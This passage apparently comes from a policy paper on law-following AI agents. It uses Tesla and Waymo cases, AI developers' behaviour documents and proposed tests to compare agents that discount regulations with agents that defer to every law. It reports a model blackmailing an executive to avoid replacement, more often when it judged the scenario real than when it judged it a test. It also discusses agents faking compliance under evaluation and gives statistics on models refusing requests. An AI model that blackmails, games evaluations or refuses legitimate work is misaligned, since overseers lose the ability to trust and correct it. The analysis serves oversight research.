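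Wrong forecasts lead to wrong policies. In the invented market, a million agents discount the size limit and ship about 300,000 undersized boxes a day. If the developer restores the limit to full weight one weekend without telling anyone, those violations stop. If the agency hired extra inspectors that month, it will probably credit them with the drop and hire more. If the developer later brings the discount back, the agency may conclude that crews have found a new way to cheat.

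### Announced rules and actual practice

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described eight ways a ruler can fail to make law, including keeping the rules secret, changing them so often that nobody can rely on them, and announcing rules that officials then don't apply. Fuller thought law involves a kind of bargain in which people plan their conduct around the announced rules, and in return officials judge them only by those rules.

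Fuller was writing about officials, so his requirement applies directly if the fisheries agency uses an AI agent to inspect catches, because official action would differ from the statute if the agent gave it less weight without announcing this. The requirement applies to a wholesaler's agent only by analogy, but the analogy becomes stronger as agents handle more of the trade. Suppose a crew buys a coarser net so that it will land only fish above the legal minimum size. If most buyers' agents accept one in four boxes of undersized fish, the crew has spent money and lost part of its catch to meet a standard that its rivals can ignore, and it has no way of finding this out.

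Publishing the discount would at least let the crew know about it. Practice would still differ from the statute, which is a defect by Fuller's standard, but rivals, courts and legislators could respond to it. If the discount is hidden, people cannot plan around either the written rule or the rule applied in practice, and the developer can change the latter whenever it likes.

A developer might defend secrecy by citing Dan-Cohen's soundproof rooms, since operators who learn how lenient an agent is will take advantage of it. The developer could instead file its discounts confidentially with the agency. The agency could then predict the agent's behavior, but the crew still wouldn't know which laws the agent discounts. Confidential filing therefore makes more sense for details that operators could exploit, such as how an agent detects split orders, than for the list of discounted laws.

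### Tesla's rolling stops

Automated driving is the main real case of companies deciding how closely software follows enacted rules. In October 2020 Tesla sent some drivers a version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software that could roll through a stop sign. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for doing so:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
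2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction must stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was good enough.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

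Human drivers also often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, although TechRadar's *54,000 Tesla EVs recalled as full self-driving mode ignores stop signs* notes that rolling stops are illegal everywhere in the United States. Tesla knowingly let its cars break a minor rule in cases that its engineers considered harmless. The law was not in doubt, because the car's software had already identified an all-way stop.

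The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. It removed the feature with a software update in February. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been "no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

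By then the feature had been on the road for about 15 months. The settings menu told drivers that the "Assertive" profile might perform rolling stops, so the regulator could easily identify the feature. Tesla could also describe exactly when it operated and switch it off remotely.

The recall is weaker evidence about how regulators treat lawbreaking itself. NHTSA can demand recalls for safety defects and failures to meet vehicle standards, not for traffic offences, and the stated reason for this recall was that rolling stops may increase the risk of a collision. So NHTSA did not accept the engineers' view that these violations were harmless, but the case doesn't show what NHTSA would have done about a violation that carried no risk.

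### Speeds above the limit

Tesla also lets drivers set how far above the speed limit the car may travel, as a percentage. In October 2025 it added a driving profile called Mad Max. Tesla wrote in its release notes that the profile "comes with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", as quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and said the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). On that view, the software carries out the driver's choice to speed.

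Several European authorities thought the designer had some responsibility too. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, became the first regulator in the European Union to approve Tesla's FSD. Drivers could set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, so it could drive at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. In June, a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against EU-wide approval (Claims Journal, *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns*, 2026). According to the Chinese journalist 周 (2026), in *自动驾驶可以超速？*, the authority reasoned that letting automated systems systematically exceed limits could weaken the legal framework and reduce the safety benefits of automation.

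In September, a Belgian road-safety group found that FSD exceeded the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested around Brussels (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). That month, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, argued that regulators should reject FSD's speed offset setting (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026).

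Tesla then asked the RDW to approve a smaller margin, and on 3 November the RDW agreed to a cap of 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The setting now returns to zero each time the car starts (IT之家, 2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*), and the RDW notified nine other countries that had relied on its approval of the change. Germany had said it would support EU-wide approval if Tesla made this cut and renamed the system. On 16 November the RDW approved further restrictions, including one requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*). Member states could vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

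Many human drivers exceed the limit by more than 10%, and this did not persuade the critics. But the RDW and Germany did accept some speeding, since a car with the new cap can still travel at 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Supporters of authority weighting can fairly cite this as a case of regulators accepting a small, visible departure from a rule. It is weaker support for letting a developer decide alone how much less weight to give a law, because here public authorities knew the figure, negotiated over it and told each other when it changed.

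### Violations that nobody wrote into the software

Engineers had specified the rolling stop, but software can also break the law without anyone choosing that it should. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covering about 2.9 million vehicles. Drivers and others had reported that cars ran red lights or turned into lanes of oncoming traffic. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action there.

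Nobody has suggested that Tesla wanted its cars to run red lights. With version 12 of its driving software, released widely in 2024, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a neural network trained on video. A regulator can't read a list of conditions in a trained network, as it can with the seven conditions for a rolling stop.

NHTSA therefore had to ask for much more. In its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it requested a timeline of each reported crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation, with what the car detected, planned to do and showed the driver. It also asked about every warning the system gives when taking an action that may violate a traffic law. Tesla had to describe and explain each relevant software change, including any it expected to make in the next 120 days. This is close to everything a regulator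 needs for a forecast, but NHTSA could ask for it only after people had been hurt.

Of the 58 reports in the agency's opening figures, 14 involved crashes, and 41 of the other 44 were complaints from the public. People complain when a car frightens them, but a wholesaler has no reason to complain about an agent that ships undersized fish at a profit. A fisheries agency that relied on complaints might not learn about such shipments for a long time.

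Regulators are also becoming less able to point to a responsible driver. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles that drive themselves, exceed speed limits in active school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists one complaint and three social media videos as evidence, so the allegation may be wrong. If it is right, the agency cannot say that a supervising driver chose the speed.

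Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had a reputation for excessive caution. In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its cars had begun to drive more like impatient human taxi drivers, and the company explained that overly passive cars had been disrupting traffic. No published number shows how assertive the cars are, so outsiders had to notice the change by watching them drive. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, had stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because it had no driver. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice of noncompliance to the company instead.

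Waymo also recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because the cars could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported more violations after the company said it had updated the software to fix the problem. There is no evidence that the more assertive style caused these violations, but they show that a company may be wrong about what its own update will change.

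### Whether automated cars should ever break road rules

In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that recommend changes to the law, asked whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement, for instance to let an ambulance pass. They also asked whether it should ever exceed the speed limit within the tolerance that police already allow, or edge forward through pedestrians who are blocking its path. British police guidance generally suggests taking action only from 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

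In their final report in 2022, the Commissions called for vehicles that drive safely and legally, a regulator to deal with infractions, and government and industry to keep discussing how road rules written for people apply to software. They did not give manufacturers a list of permitted departures from those rules. Parliament largely adopted their scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which a vehicle travels legally if it does so with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

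This is a statutory legal-risk threshold, although Parliament did not put a number on it. It applies to the vehicle's driving in general, so it is closer to a limit on the share of actions that are illegal than on the risk of each action. It does not distinguish serious infractions from minor ones. The wording suits doubt and error much better than deliberate violations, since a car that its maker has programmed to drive at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone is almost certain to commit an infraction there. Ministers still have to decide what counts as acceptable, and they could be lenient.

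### From cars to general-purpose agents

A few features of driving made these deviations fairly easy to discover. Anyone on the pavement can see a car roll past a stop sign, and the rule is printed on the sign. Violations by a wholesaler's purchasing agent are in private records, and an outsider would need the invoice, the measurements and the regulation to recognise one. Perhaps a few hundred road rules apply to a car, many of them similar from place to place, while thousands of rules may apply to the agent, including food, tax, employment, customs and data-protection rules.

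Discounts may also be harder to find in a general-purpose agent than in Tesla's early software. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AI with older proposals to hard-code a small, fixed set of legal rules into a machine. They want agents that can find the relevant laws, reason about them in ordinary language and keep track of changes. Such an agent can deal with a rule its developer has never heard of, but the developer may be unable to predict what it will do. The agent could discount fish-size limits simply because people in its training data treat them as trivial.

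Regulators' powers also differ. One national regulator can make Tesla recall a feature from every car in the country. A fisheries agency can fine the wholesaler but usually has no power over the company that trained the model. The tax office and the food inspectorate would each have to discover their own part of the problem.

The objection to engineers deciding privately which violations are harmless probably carries over best to other agencies. NHTSA did not accept that a car could go through a stop sign without stopping at an empty junction, even with seven safeguards. A fisheries agency is unlikely to be more receptive to a developer that has decided, with less evidence, that taking a few undersized fish does no damage.

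### Whether uniform deference is predictable

Uniform deference lets a regulator predict an agent's behavior from the statute book alone only in easy cases, which limits predictability as an argument for it. Kolt and colleagues list decisions that a designer has to make even after deciding that an AI system should follow the law, including which jurisdiction's law applies, how to interpret it and how much assurance of compliance to require. Two agents that give every law full weight can therefore act differently if their designers made these decisions differently.

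Suppose agent A reads rules literally, applies the law where the wholesaler is based and accepts a 5% risk of breaking the law. Agent B gives more weight to a rule's purpose, applies the law where the restaurant is and accepts a 10% risk. The length limit is 40 centimetres where the wholesaler is based and 38 where the restaurant is.

| Shipment | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fish with an 8% chance of being too short under either limit | Holds | Ships |
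| Fish of exactly 39 centimetres | Holds | Ships |
| Fillets cut from undersized fish, under a rule that mentions only whole fish | Ships | Probably holds |

Neither agent is consistently stricter, so the agency can't rank them by strictness. It can also be hard to decide which jurisdiction's law an agent should follow. Kolt and colleagues mention where the system operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, deployer, user and the people it affects are located. They also ask who has the right to choose. For fish that cross a border, both limits may well apply, and a sensible agent would then follow the stricter one.

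The experiment in which 52 programmers coded the same speed limit is another warning about this. Okamoto and colleagues also found, with their purchasing assistants, that telling an agent to follow every law does not guarantee that it will.

Uniform deference removes one unknown for the agency, which is how much weight an agent gives each rule. The agency faces questions about interpretation, jurisdiction and doubt with either kind of agent, but with a weighted agent it must also predict the weight of each rule or class of rules. Grouping rules into classes reduces the number of weights, but some uncertainty remains because judges disagree about which class some offences belong to. Uniform deference also helps legislators, because when they pass a new rule they know the agent is meant to follow it in full, whereas they can't know how a weighted agent will classify it.

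This advantage is smaller than the advantage of publication. An agency could predict the behavior of an agent with three published discounts and a published risk threshold more accurately than that of a uniform agent with a secret threshold. For uniform deference to be predictable in doubtful cases, its designers have to disclose nearly as much as the designers of a weighted agent.

### How to make either design legible

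A developer can begin by publishing a legal profile of the agent. It would state which bodies of law the agent follows, how it chooses a jurisdiction, how it reads unclear rules and how much risk of breaking the law it accepts. For a weighted agent, it would also list every law with a weight below 1 and the reason. Any law not on the list would have full weight. Some developers already publish documents about how their models should behave, and they could include the profile in them.

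The agent should then log each doubtful act. For a box of fish, the entry would record the rule, the estimated probability of a violation, the evidence for it, the threshold and weight applied, any answer from a human, and the software version. The agency can test a sample instead of reading millions of entries. If it measures the fish in 1,000 shipped boxes to which agents assigned an average risk of 12%, and their estimates are accurate, it should find about 120 boxes with undersized fish, and usually between 100 and 140. If it finds 200, the agents are underestimating the risk and may be shipping boxes whose true risk exceeds the published threshold.

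Developers should give notice before an update changes any of this. NHTSA's request to be told of changes due within 120 days is a useful model. A good notice would report how many decisions differ when the old and new versions handle the same stored cases, because an update may not do what its engineers intended, as Waymo's experience with school buses suggests. Notice must also cover changes that operators make to an agent's instructions, because a sentence added by a sales manager can affect the agent's decisions as much as a new model can.

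Incident reports cover what the forecast did not predict. They should include confirmed violations, any violation the agent knowingly committed, and clusters of doubtful cases about the same rule, even if no harm has occurred.

For the wholesaler's weighted agent, the records might look like this, with invented figures:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Legal profile | Accepts a 5% risk of illegality; the size limit has a weight of 0.2, all other laws 1 |
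| Log entry | Unmeasured box, 15% chance of being undersized, shipped under version 3.2 |
| Notice of change | Version 3.3 gives the size limit full weight from 1 March; 2,500 of 10,000 stored decisions change |
| Incident report | Restaurants found undersized fish in 31 boxes from one boat |

A prosecutor could use an operator's logs as evidence, so a wholesaler might prefer an agent that keeps none. Legislators could counter this by penalising missing records and by treating a complete log as evidence of reasonable care, which would fit the Canadian defence for regulatory offences. Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle. NHTSA lets Tesla request confidential treatment for parts of its answers, but failing to answer can cost the company up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

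In high-stakes settings, especially government, O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and require anyone who wanted to deploy an agent to demonstrate first that it is law-following. With Tesla, for example, NHTSA acted on the rolling stop after 15 months of use, whereas the Dutch regulator, the RDW, had to approve the European system before drivers could use it and later approved the changes to it. Prior approval made a public body openly responsible for the decision and gave other countries a specific decision to oppose. It did not make the RDW strict, since the regulator initially accepted speeds 50% above the limit.

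### What current law requires

No law in the United States or the European Union appears to require developers to publish which laws their general-purpose agents follow or how much weight the agents give each one. The closest American statutes deal with catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, to issue a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act also requires incident reports, within 72 hours. These laws already contain disclosure, notice and reporting duties like those in the procedure above, but a non-catastrophic harm, such as a million boxes of undersized fish, would not trigger them.

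The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging and the reporting of serious incidents for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These requirements do not yet apply, and they would not normally cover an agent that buys fish. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents, but an ordinary regulatory breach would rarely count as one.

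A fisheries agency with the power to license wholesalers need not wait for a general AI law. It could require a published profile, a log and notice of updates as conditions of the licence. Wholesalers would then have a reason to choose a developer willing to supply them, although a small firm might not find one.

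## Testing which design an AI system follows

A published legal profile would show a fisheries agency how a developer intends an agent to treat the law, but the agency would still have to check that the agent behaves that way. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish long documents about how their models should behave. Both have written about law, but neither appears to have published an authority weight or a legal-risk threshold.

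### OpenAI's Model Spec

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, included the rule "Comply with applicable laws", as listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The word "applicable" allows for differences between jurisdictions, but the rule does not distinguish criminal laws from regulations.

In the February version, OpenAI (2025) kept that heading and wrote under it that the assistant "must not engage in illegal activity", which covers both producing illegal content and "directly taking illegal actions". Neither the businesses that build on OpenAI's models nor their users could override the rule. This is close to uniform deference, in effect setting *w* at 1 for every law. An agent that knows the fish are too short would have to refuse both to ship them and to write the false label. OpenAI noted that legality can be complex and may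 depend on where the business and the user are, but it gave no other guidance about the unmeasured box, so the rule does not specify *t*.

By October, OpenAI (2025) had softened the wording to say that the assistant "should operate within applicable legal constraints", consistent with a short list of red-line principles on human safety and human rights. If a local law conflicts with those principles, the model may refuse a request or still provide safety-critical information. This exception applies to both crimes and regulations, and resembles the one Kolt and colleagues make for laws that support atrocities.

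OpenAI also gave the rule a slightly lower rank. Businesses and users still cannot override it, but OpenAI can, through a system message that the business using the model may never see. The sections on copyright and privacy have the highest rank, which even a system message cannot override. So OpenAI ranks some legal subjects above the general duty to obey the law, but the ranking doesn't correspond to fault, since American copyright law makes people liable even for infringement they didn't know about. The ranks determine who may change an instruction, not how much risk of breaking the law the agent may take.

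On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Obedience to law is not one of them. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" when it explains what its highest-ranking rules are meant to prevent. It puts less on physical harm, which he thinks is a mistake. He also reports a new note that models should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work, which could help when a wholesaler splits a fraud among several agents.

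"Applicable laws" again covers every kind of law, so the wording still leans towards uniform deference. The new emphasis on judgement could weaken that deference. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and a model with that much discretion might decide that nobody minds if a fish breaks a legal size limit by a centimetre. OpenAI seems wary of this. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company does not want models to choose which instructions to obey according to their own view of what is good for society. A model that discounted a statute on moral grounds would be making a similar choice about laws.

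### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-access models. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and the contrast extends to law. The version published in January 2026, which Anthropic announced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), contains a few absolute limits, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. It includes the rule of law among many values that Claude should weigh, rather than making obedience to the law in general an absolute limit, and expects Claude to follow relevant laws as a conscientious professional would.

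This differs from both uniform deference and authority weighting, because a value that the model weighs case by case has no fixed weight. Claude might give the size limit less force than the law against fraud in one case and just as much in another. But Anthropic did not tell Claude to discount regulation as a class, and it specifically protected some regulation. A business may not use Claude to act illegally against the people it is serving, and Anthropic's examples include unauthorised data collection and breaches of consumer protection law.

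Both companies warn that their models do not always behave as the documents describe, so a regulator who wants to know what an agent will do with the fish needs evidence about its behaviour.

### Requests to break bad rules

Some of that evidence comes from *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), co-written by Seth Lazar, the philosopher who imagined Pre-Emptopolis. The study tested whether language models consider the merits of a rule before refusing to help someone break it. The researchers used a model to write 1,290 requests for practical help in getting around a rule. In 209 control cases the rule was sound. In the rest, the authority had no right to make the rule, its content was indefensible, someone was applying it unfairly, or the person had a compelling reason for an exception. One request came from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. The researchers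 kept only cases in which a reasonable, politically moderate person would see the problem at once.

They sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. GPT-5.4 then graded the answers with the models' names removed, and human reviewers agreed closely with its grades on which answers gave real help.

The models declined 75.4% of the requests to evade defective rules and helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the control requests. "Declined" includes long, sympathetic answers that suggested a complaint or a lawyer but did not enable the person to do what they had asked about. Some requests called for knowledge that other people could use dangerously, which would be a good reason to refuse. But the models still declined 59.6% of the requests about defective rules that did not call for such knowledge.

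In 57.5% of the defective-rule cases, the model considered whether the defect undermined the rule. That figure is probably too high, because GPT-5.4 gave credit for this reasoning more readily than the human reviewers. More than half of the refusals also contained this reasoning, so models often recognised a problem with the rule and refused anyway. A tester therefore can't find out how an agent weights laws just by asking it what it thinks of them.

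The models varied widely. Five configurations of GPT-5.4 helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the defective-rule requests, and longer reasoning made no real difference. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but it also helped with 33.5% of the controls. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok was more permissive, not more discerning. It helped with defective rules only 1.7 times as often as with sound ones, compared with nearly six times for the models as a whole. But its gap between the two was 24.5 percentage points, slightly larger than the average of about 20, so a tester who published only the gap would make Grok look better than average at telling good rules from bad.

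The study's 75.4% refusal rate is weak evidence of uniform deference taken too far. Only 256 of the 1,290 cases, about a fifth, involve rules made by governments. The others involve rules made by landlords, employers, schools, families and other private authorities, which a law-following AI has no special reason to obey. The defective rules are also unlike most regulation. Supporters of authority weighting want an agent to give somewhat less weight even to valid rules, such as a size limit, and not only to absurd or tyrannical ones. Only 37 cases involve sound rules made by governments, and Pattison and colleagues did not compare regulatory offences with fault-based crimes.

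The models were also giving advice, while the wholesaler's agent takes actions itself. A model might refuse to tell a stranger how to get undersized fish past an inspector, yet ship such fish itself when a manager gives it a margin target. The purchasing assistants that chose toner suppliers had a task to carry out, but the only law involved was a regulation.

### A matched test

To find out whether an agent gives regulations less weight than other laws, a tester needs pairs of scenarios that differ only in the kind of law. The agent should be able to act in each scenario, using a stock list, an email account and the power to book a lorry. The tester then records whether the agent ships the goods, which is much better evidence than what it writes about doing so.

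Suppose the agent can sell frozen fish as fresh in one scenario, which would cost the restaurant 400, and ship undersized fish in the other, which would do 400 worth of damage to the fishery. The profit is 300 and the maximum fine is the same in both. Equalising the probability of illegality is harder, because doubt about the facts can rule out fraud but not a strict-liability offence. The tester can avoid this problem by making the facts certain and the law uncertain. In each scenario, the agent's files would contain a lawyer's opinion that there is a 15% chance a court would apply the statute to this kind of sale. Misunderstanding what a statute covers is usually no defence, so the probability of illegality is about 15% in both scenarios.

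Even then, selling frozen fish as fresh involves a lie, while shipping undersized fish does not. An agent that refuses the sale more often may be objecting to the lie, which an agent that defers equally to all laws may also do. The tester should therefore also run both scenarios in an imaginary country where no law forbids either act. How much more often the agent refuses when a law exists then shows how much weight it gives that law.

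The table gives invented results for two agents, with 200 different scenarios behind each count.

| Agent and act | Refusals with no law | Refusals with the law | Refusals added by the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C, frozen fish sold as fresh | 120 | 180 | 60 |
| Agent C, undersized fish | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Agent D, frozen fish sold as fresh | 120 | 180 | 60 |
| Agent D, undersized fish | 20 | 32 | 12 |

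With the laws in force, both agents refuse the false description far more often than the undersized fish. These totals alone would make both agents appear to discount regulation, because they include refusals that the agents would make without the laws. Each law adds 60 refusals for agent C, so nothing suggests that it gives the size limit less weight. It refuses the false description more often even when neither law is in force. For agent D, the law against fraud adds 60 refusals and the size limit adds 12, which looks like authority weighting.

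These counts don't prove that agent D uses a weight of 0.2, even though 12 is a fifth of 60, because refusals need not rise in proportion to a law's weight. The size limit raises agent D's refusal rate by 24 percentage points less than the fraud law does, plus or minus about 10 points. Agent C's difference is zero, plus or minus about 11 points, so agent C could still be applying a mild discount. Running the same scenario 200 times would not help much, because the agent might give the same response each time.

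A second round of tests can measure the weight more directly and show which decision rule the agent follows. The tester varies the lawyer's estimate from 1% to 100% and notes the highest risk at which the agent still goes ahead. With the earlier figures of a 5% threshold, a violation cost of 1,000 and a profit of 300, the designs would produce these limits:

| Design | Highest risk under the fraud law | Highest risk under the size limit | If the profit doubles |
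|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, threshold rule | 5% | 5% | No change |
| Size limit at 0.2, threshold rule | 5% | 25% | No change |
| Equal weights, cost rule | 30% | 30% | Both rise to 60% |
| Size limit at 0.2, cost rule | 30% | Ships even at 100% | The fraud limit rises to 60% |

A real model won't switch so neatly from shipping to refusing, but the tester can look for the risk at which it refuses half the time. The 100% case is worth running even if time is short, because it shows whether the agent will knowingly break the law. Another useful test adds a note that no inspector is on duty this week. If the agent then ships more boxes given the same legal opinion, it is probably calculating the wholesaler's risk of punishment, as an AI henchman would.

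### Other causes of a gap

Agent D's results could have causes other than a discount on regulation. The agent may rate fraud as more harmful even when the scenario states that the two acts do equal harm, because most of its training text describes fraud as more serious. The tester can vary the stated harm from 40 to 4,000 and see whether the agent still treats the two laws differently at every level. If the difference disappears once the harm from the short fish is obvious, the agent was probably responding to severity.

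Familiarity is a harder problem, because models have read far more about fraud than about fish lengths, and an agent may obey a well-known law more readily than an obscure one of the same kind. The tester should add some famous regulatory rules, such as the ban on selling alcohol to minors, and some little-known fault-based crimes. The tester can also invent statutes of both kinds, as long as they are the same length, come from the same legislature and use equally firm wording. Some of the fraud scenarios should omit the word "fraud", since developers train models to refuse requests that contain such words, and a refusal of that kind is little evidence of how the agent weighs law.

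The law against fraud and the size limit also differ in fault, moral wrongness and regulatory purpose. To find out which difference matters, the tester can add offences that combine these features differently, such as Rhea's knowing but harmless disposal of waste without a permit, or the knowing sale of contaminated medicine, which is a strict-liability offence. If agent D treats the permit offence as seriously as fraud, it may be sorting laws by fault. If it treats only the medicine offence that seriously, it is more likely to be sorting them by moral wrongness.

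An agent may ship the box because it never looked up the size limit, rather than because it gave the law less weight. The tester should check the logs for such runs and count them separately, along with runs in which the agent asks a human for advice and so neither ships nor refuses. Whether the agent reports the manager is a separate question, because an agent that holds the box without reporting anyone has still followed the law. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality".

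Finally, the tester should test the product the wholesaler will run. Pattison and colleagues sent their requests with no system prompt, which makes models easier to compare but leaves out the instructions a developer or sales manager would add.

### From the test to the quay

An agent may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Hernandez Delgado's critique of law-following AI centres on this worry. He accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, but doubts that developers can make legal compliance last. He warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent appears law-abiding during evaluation and breaks the law once oversight weakens. He proposes a benchmark for detecting this behaviour, training that makes lawful conduct part of a model's self-image, and continued monitoring after deployment.

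His evidence comes largely from experiments in which models blackmailed or deceived people without being instructed to. Those models misbehaved during tests, so the experiments do not directly show that a model can pass a test and then defect. A result from Anthropic's 2025 research on agentic misalignment comes closer to showing this. Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and it did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. The model is old now, and its written conclusion may not have caused its behavior. Even so, the difference is large enough that anyone testing law-following agents should plan for it.

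Recognising the test could make an agent look law-abiding, and it could also reverse the result of a matched test. Suppose agent D recognises half of its scenarios as tests and refuses every act that a law forbids in those scenarios, while its behaviour where no law applies stays the same. Refusals of the false description then rise from 180 to 190 out of 200, and refusals of the undersized fish rise from 32 to 116. The fraud law now appears to add 70 refusals and the size limit 96, so an agent that heavily discounts regulation would seem to give it more weight than the law against fraud.

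OpenAI has tried to address this by instructing its models. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec told them to act as if the side effects of their actions were real, even in what looks like a simulation or an evaluation, and Mowshowitz quotes a similar rule from the 2026 version. The instruction may help, but testers cannot assume that models follow it, because the test is partly meant to find out whether models follow instructions. It is better to build scenarios from real orders, including the usual invoices and unrelated emails, and then compare refusal rates in the test with those in the agent's working logs. If the agent refuses 58% of doubtful boxes in the test and 16% of similar boxes at work, the test has failed to show how much weight the agent gives different laws in its actual work.

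Regulators can also test agents without an artificial scenario, by comparing their behaviour before and after a law changes. Suppose the fisheries agency raises the minimum length from 38 to 40 centimetres on 1 March. A box of 39-centimetre fish becomes illegal overnight, although the profit and the harm from one box stay the same. If agents shipped 95% of such boxes in February and still ship 80% in March, the new limit has had little effect on them. The agency would first have to rule out simpler explanations, such as that the agents have not yet learned of the change. It could then compare the result with how the same agents respond when legislators extend a fraud statute, although that happens much less often.
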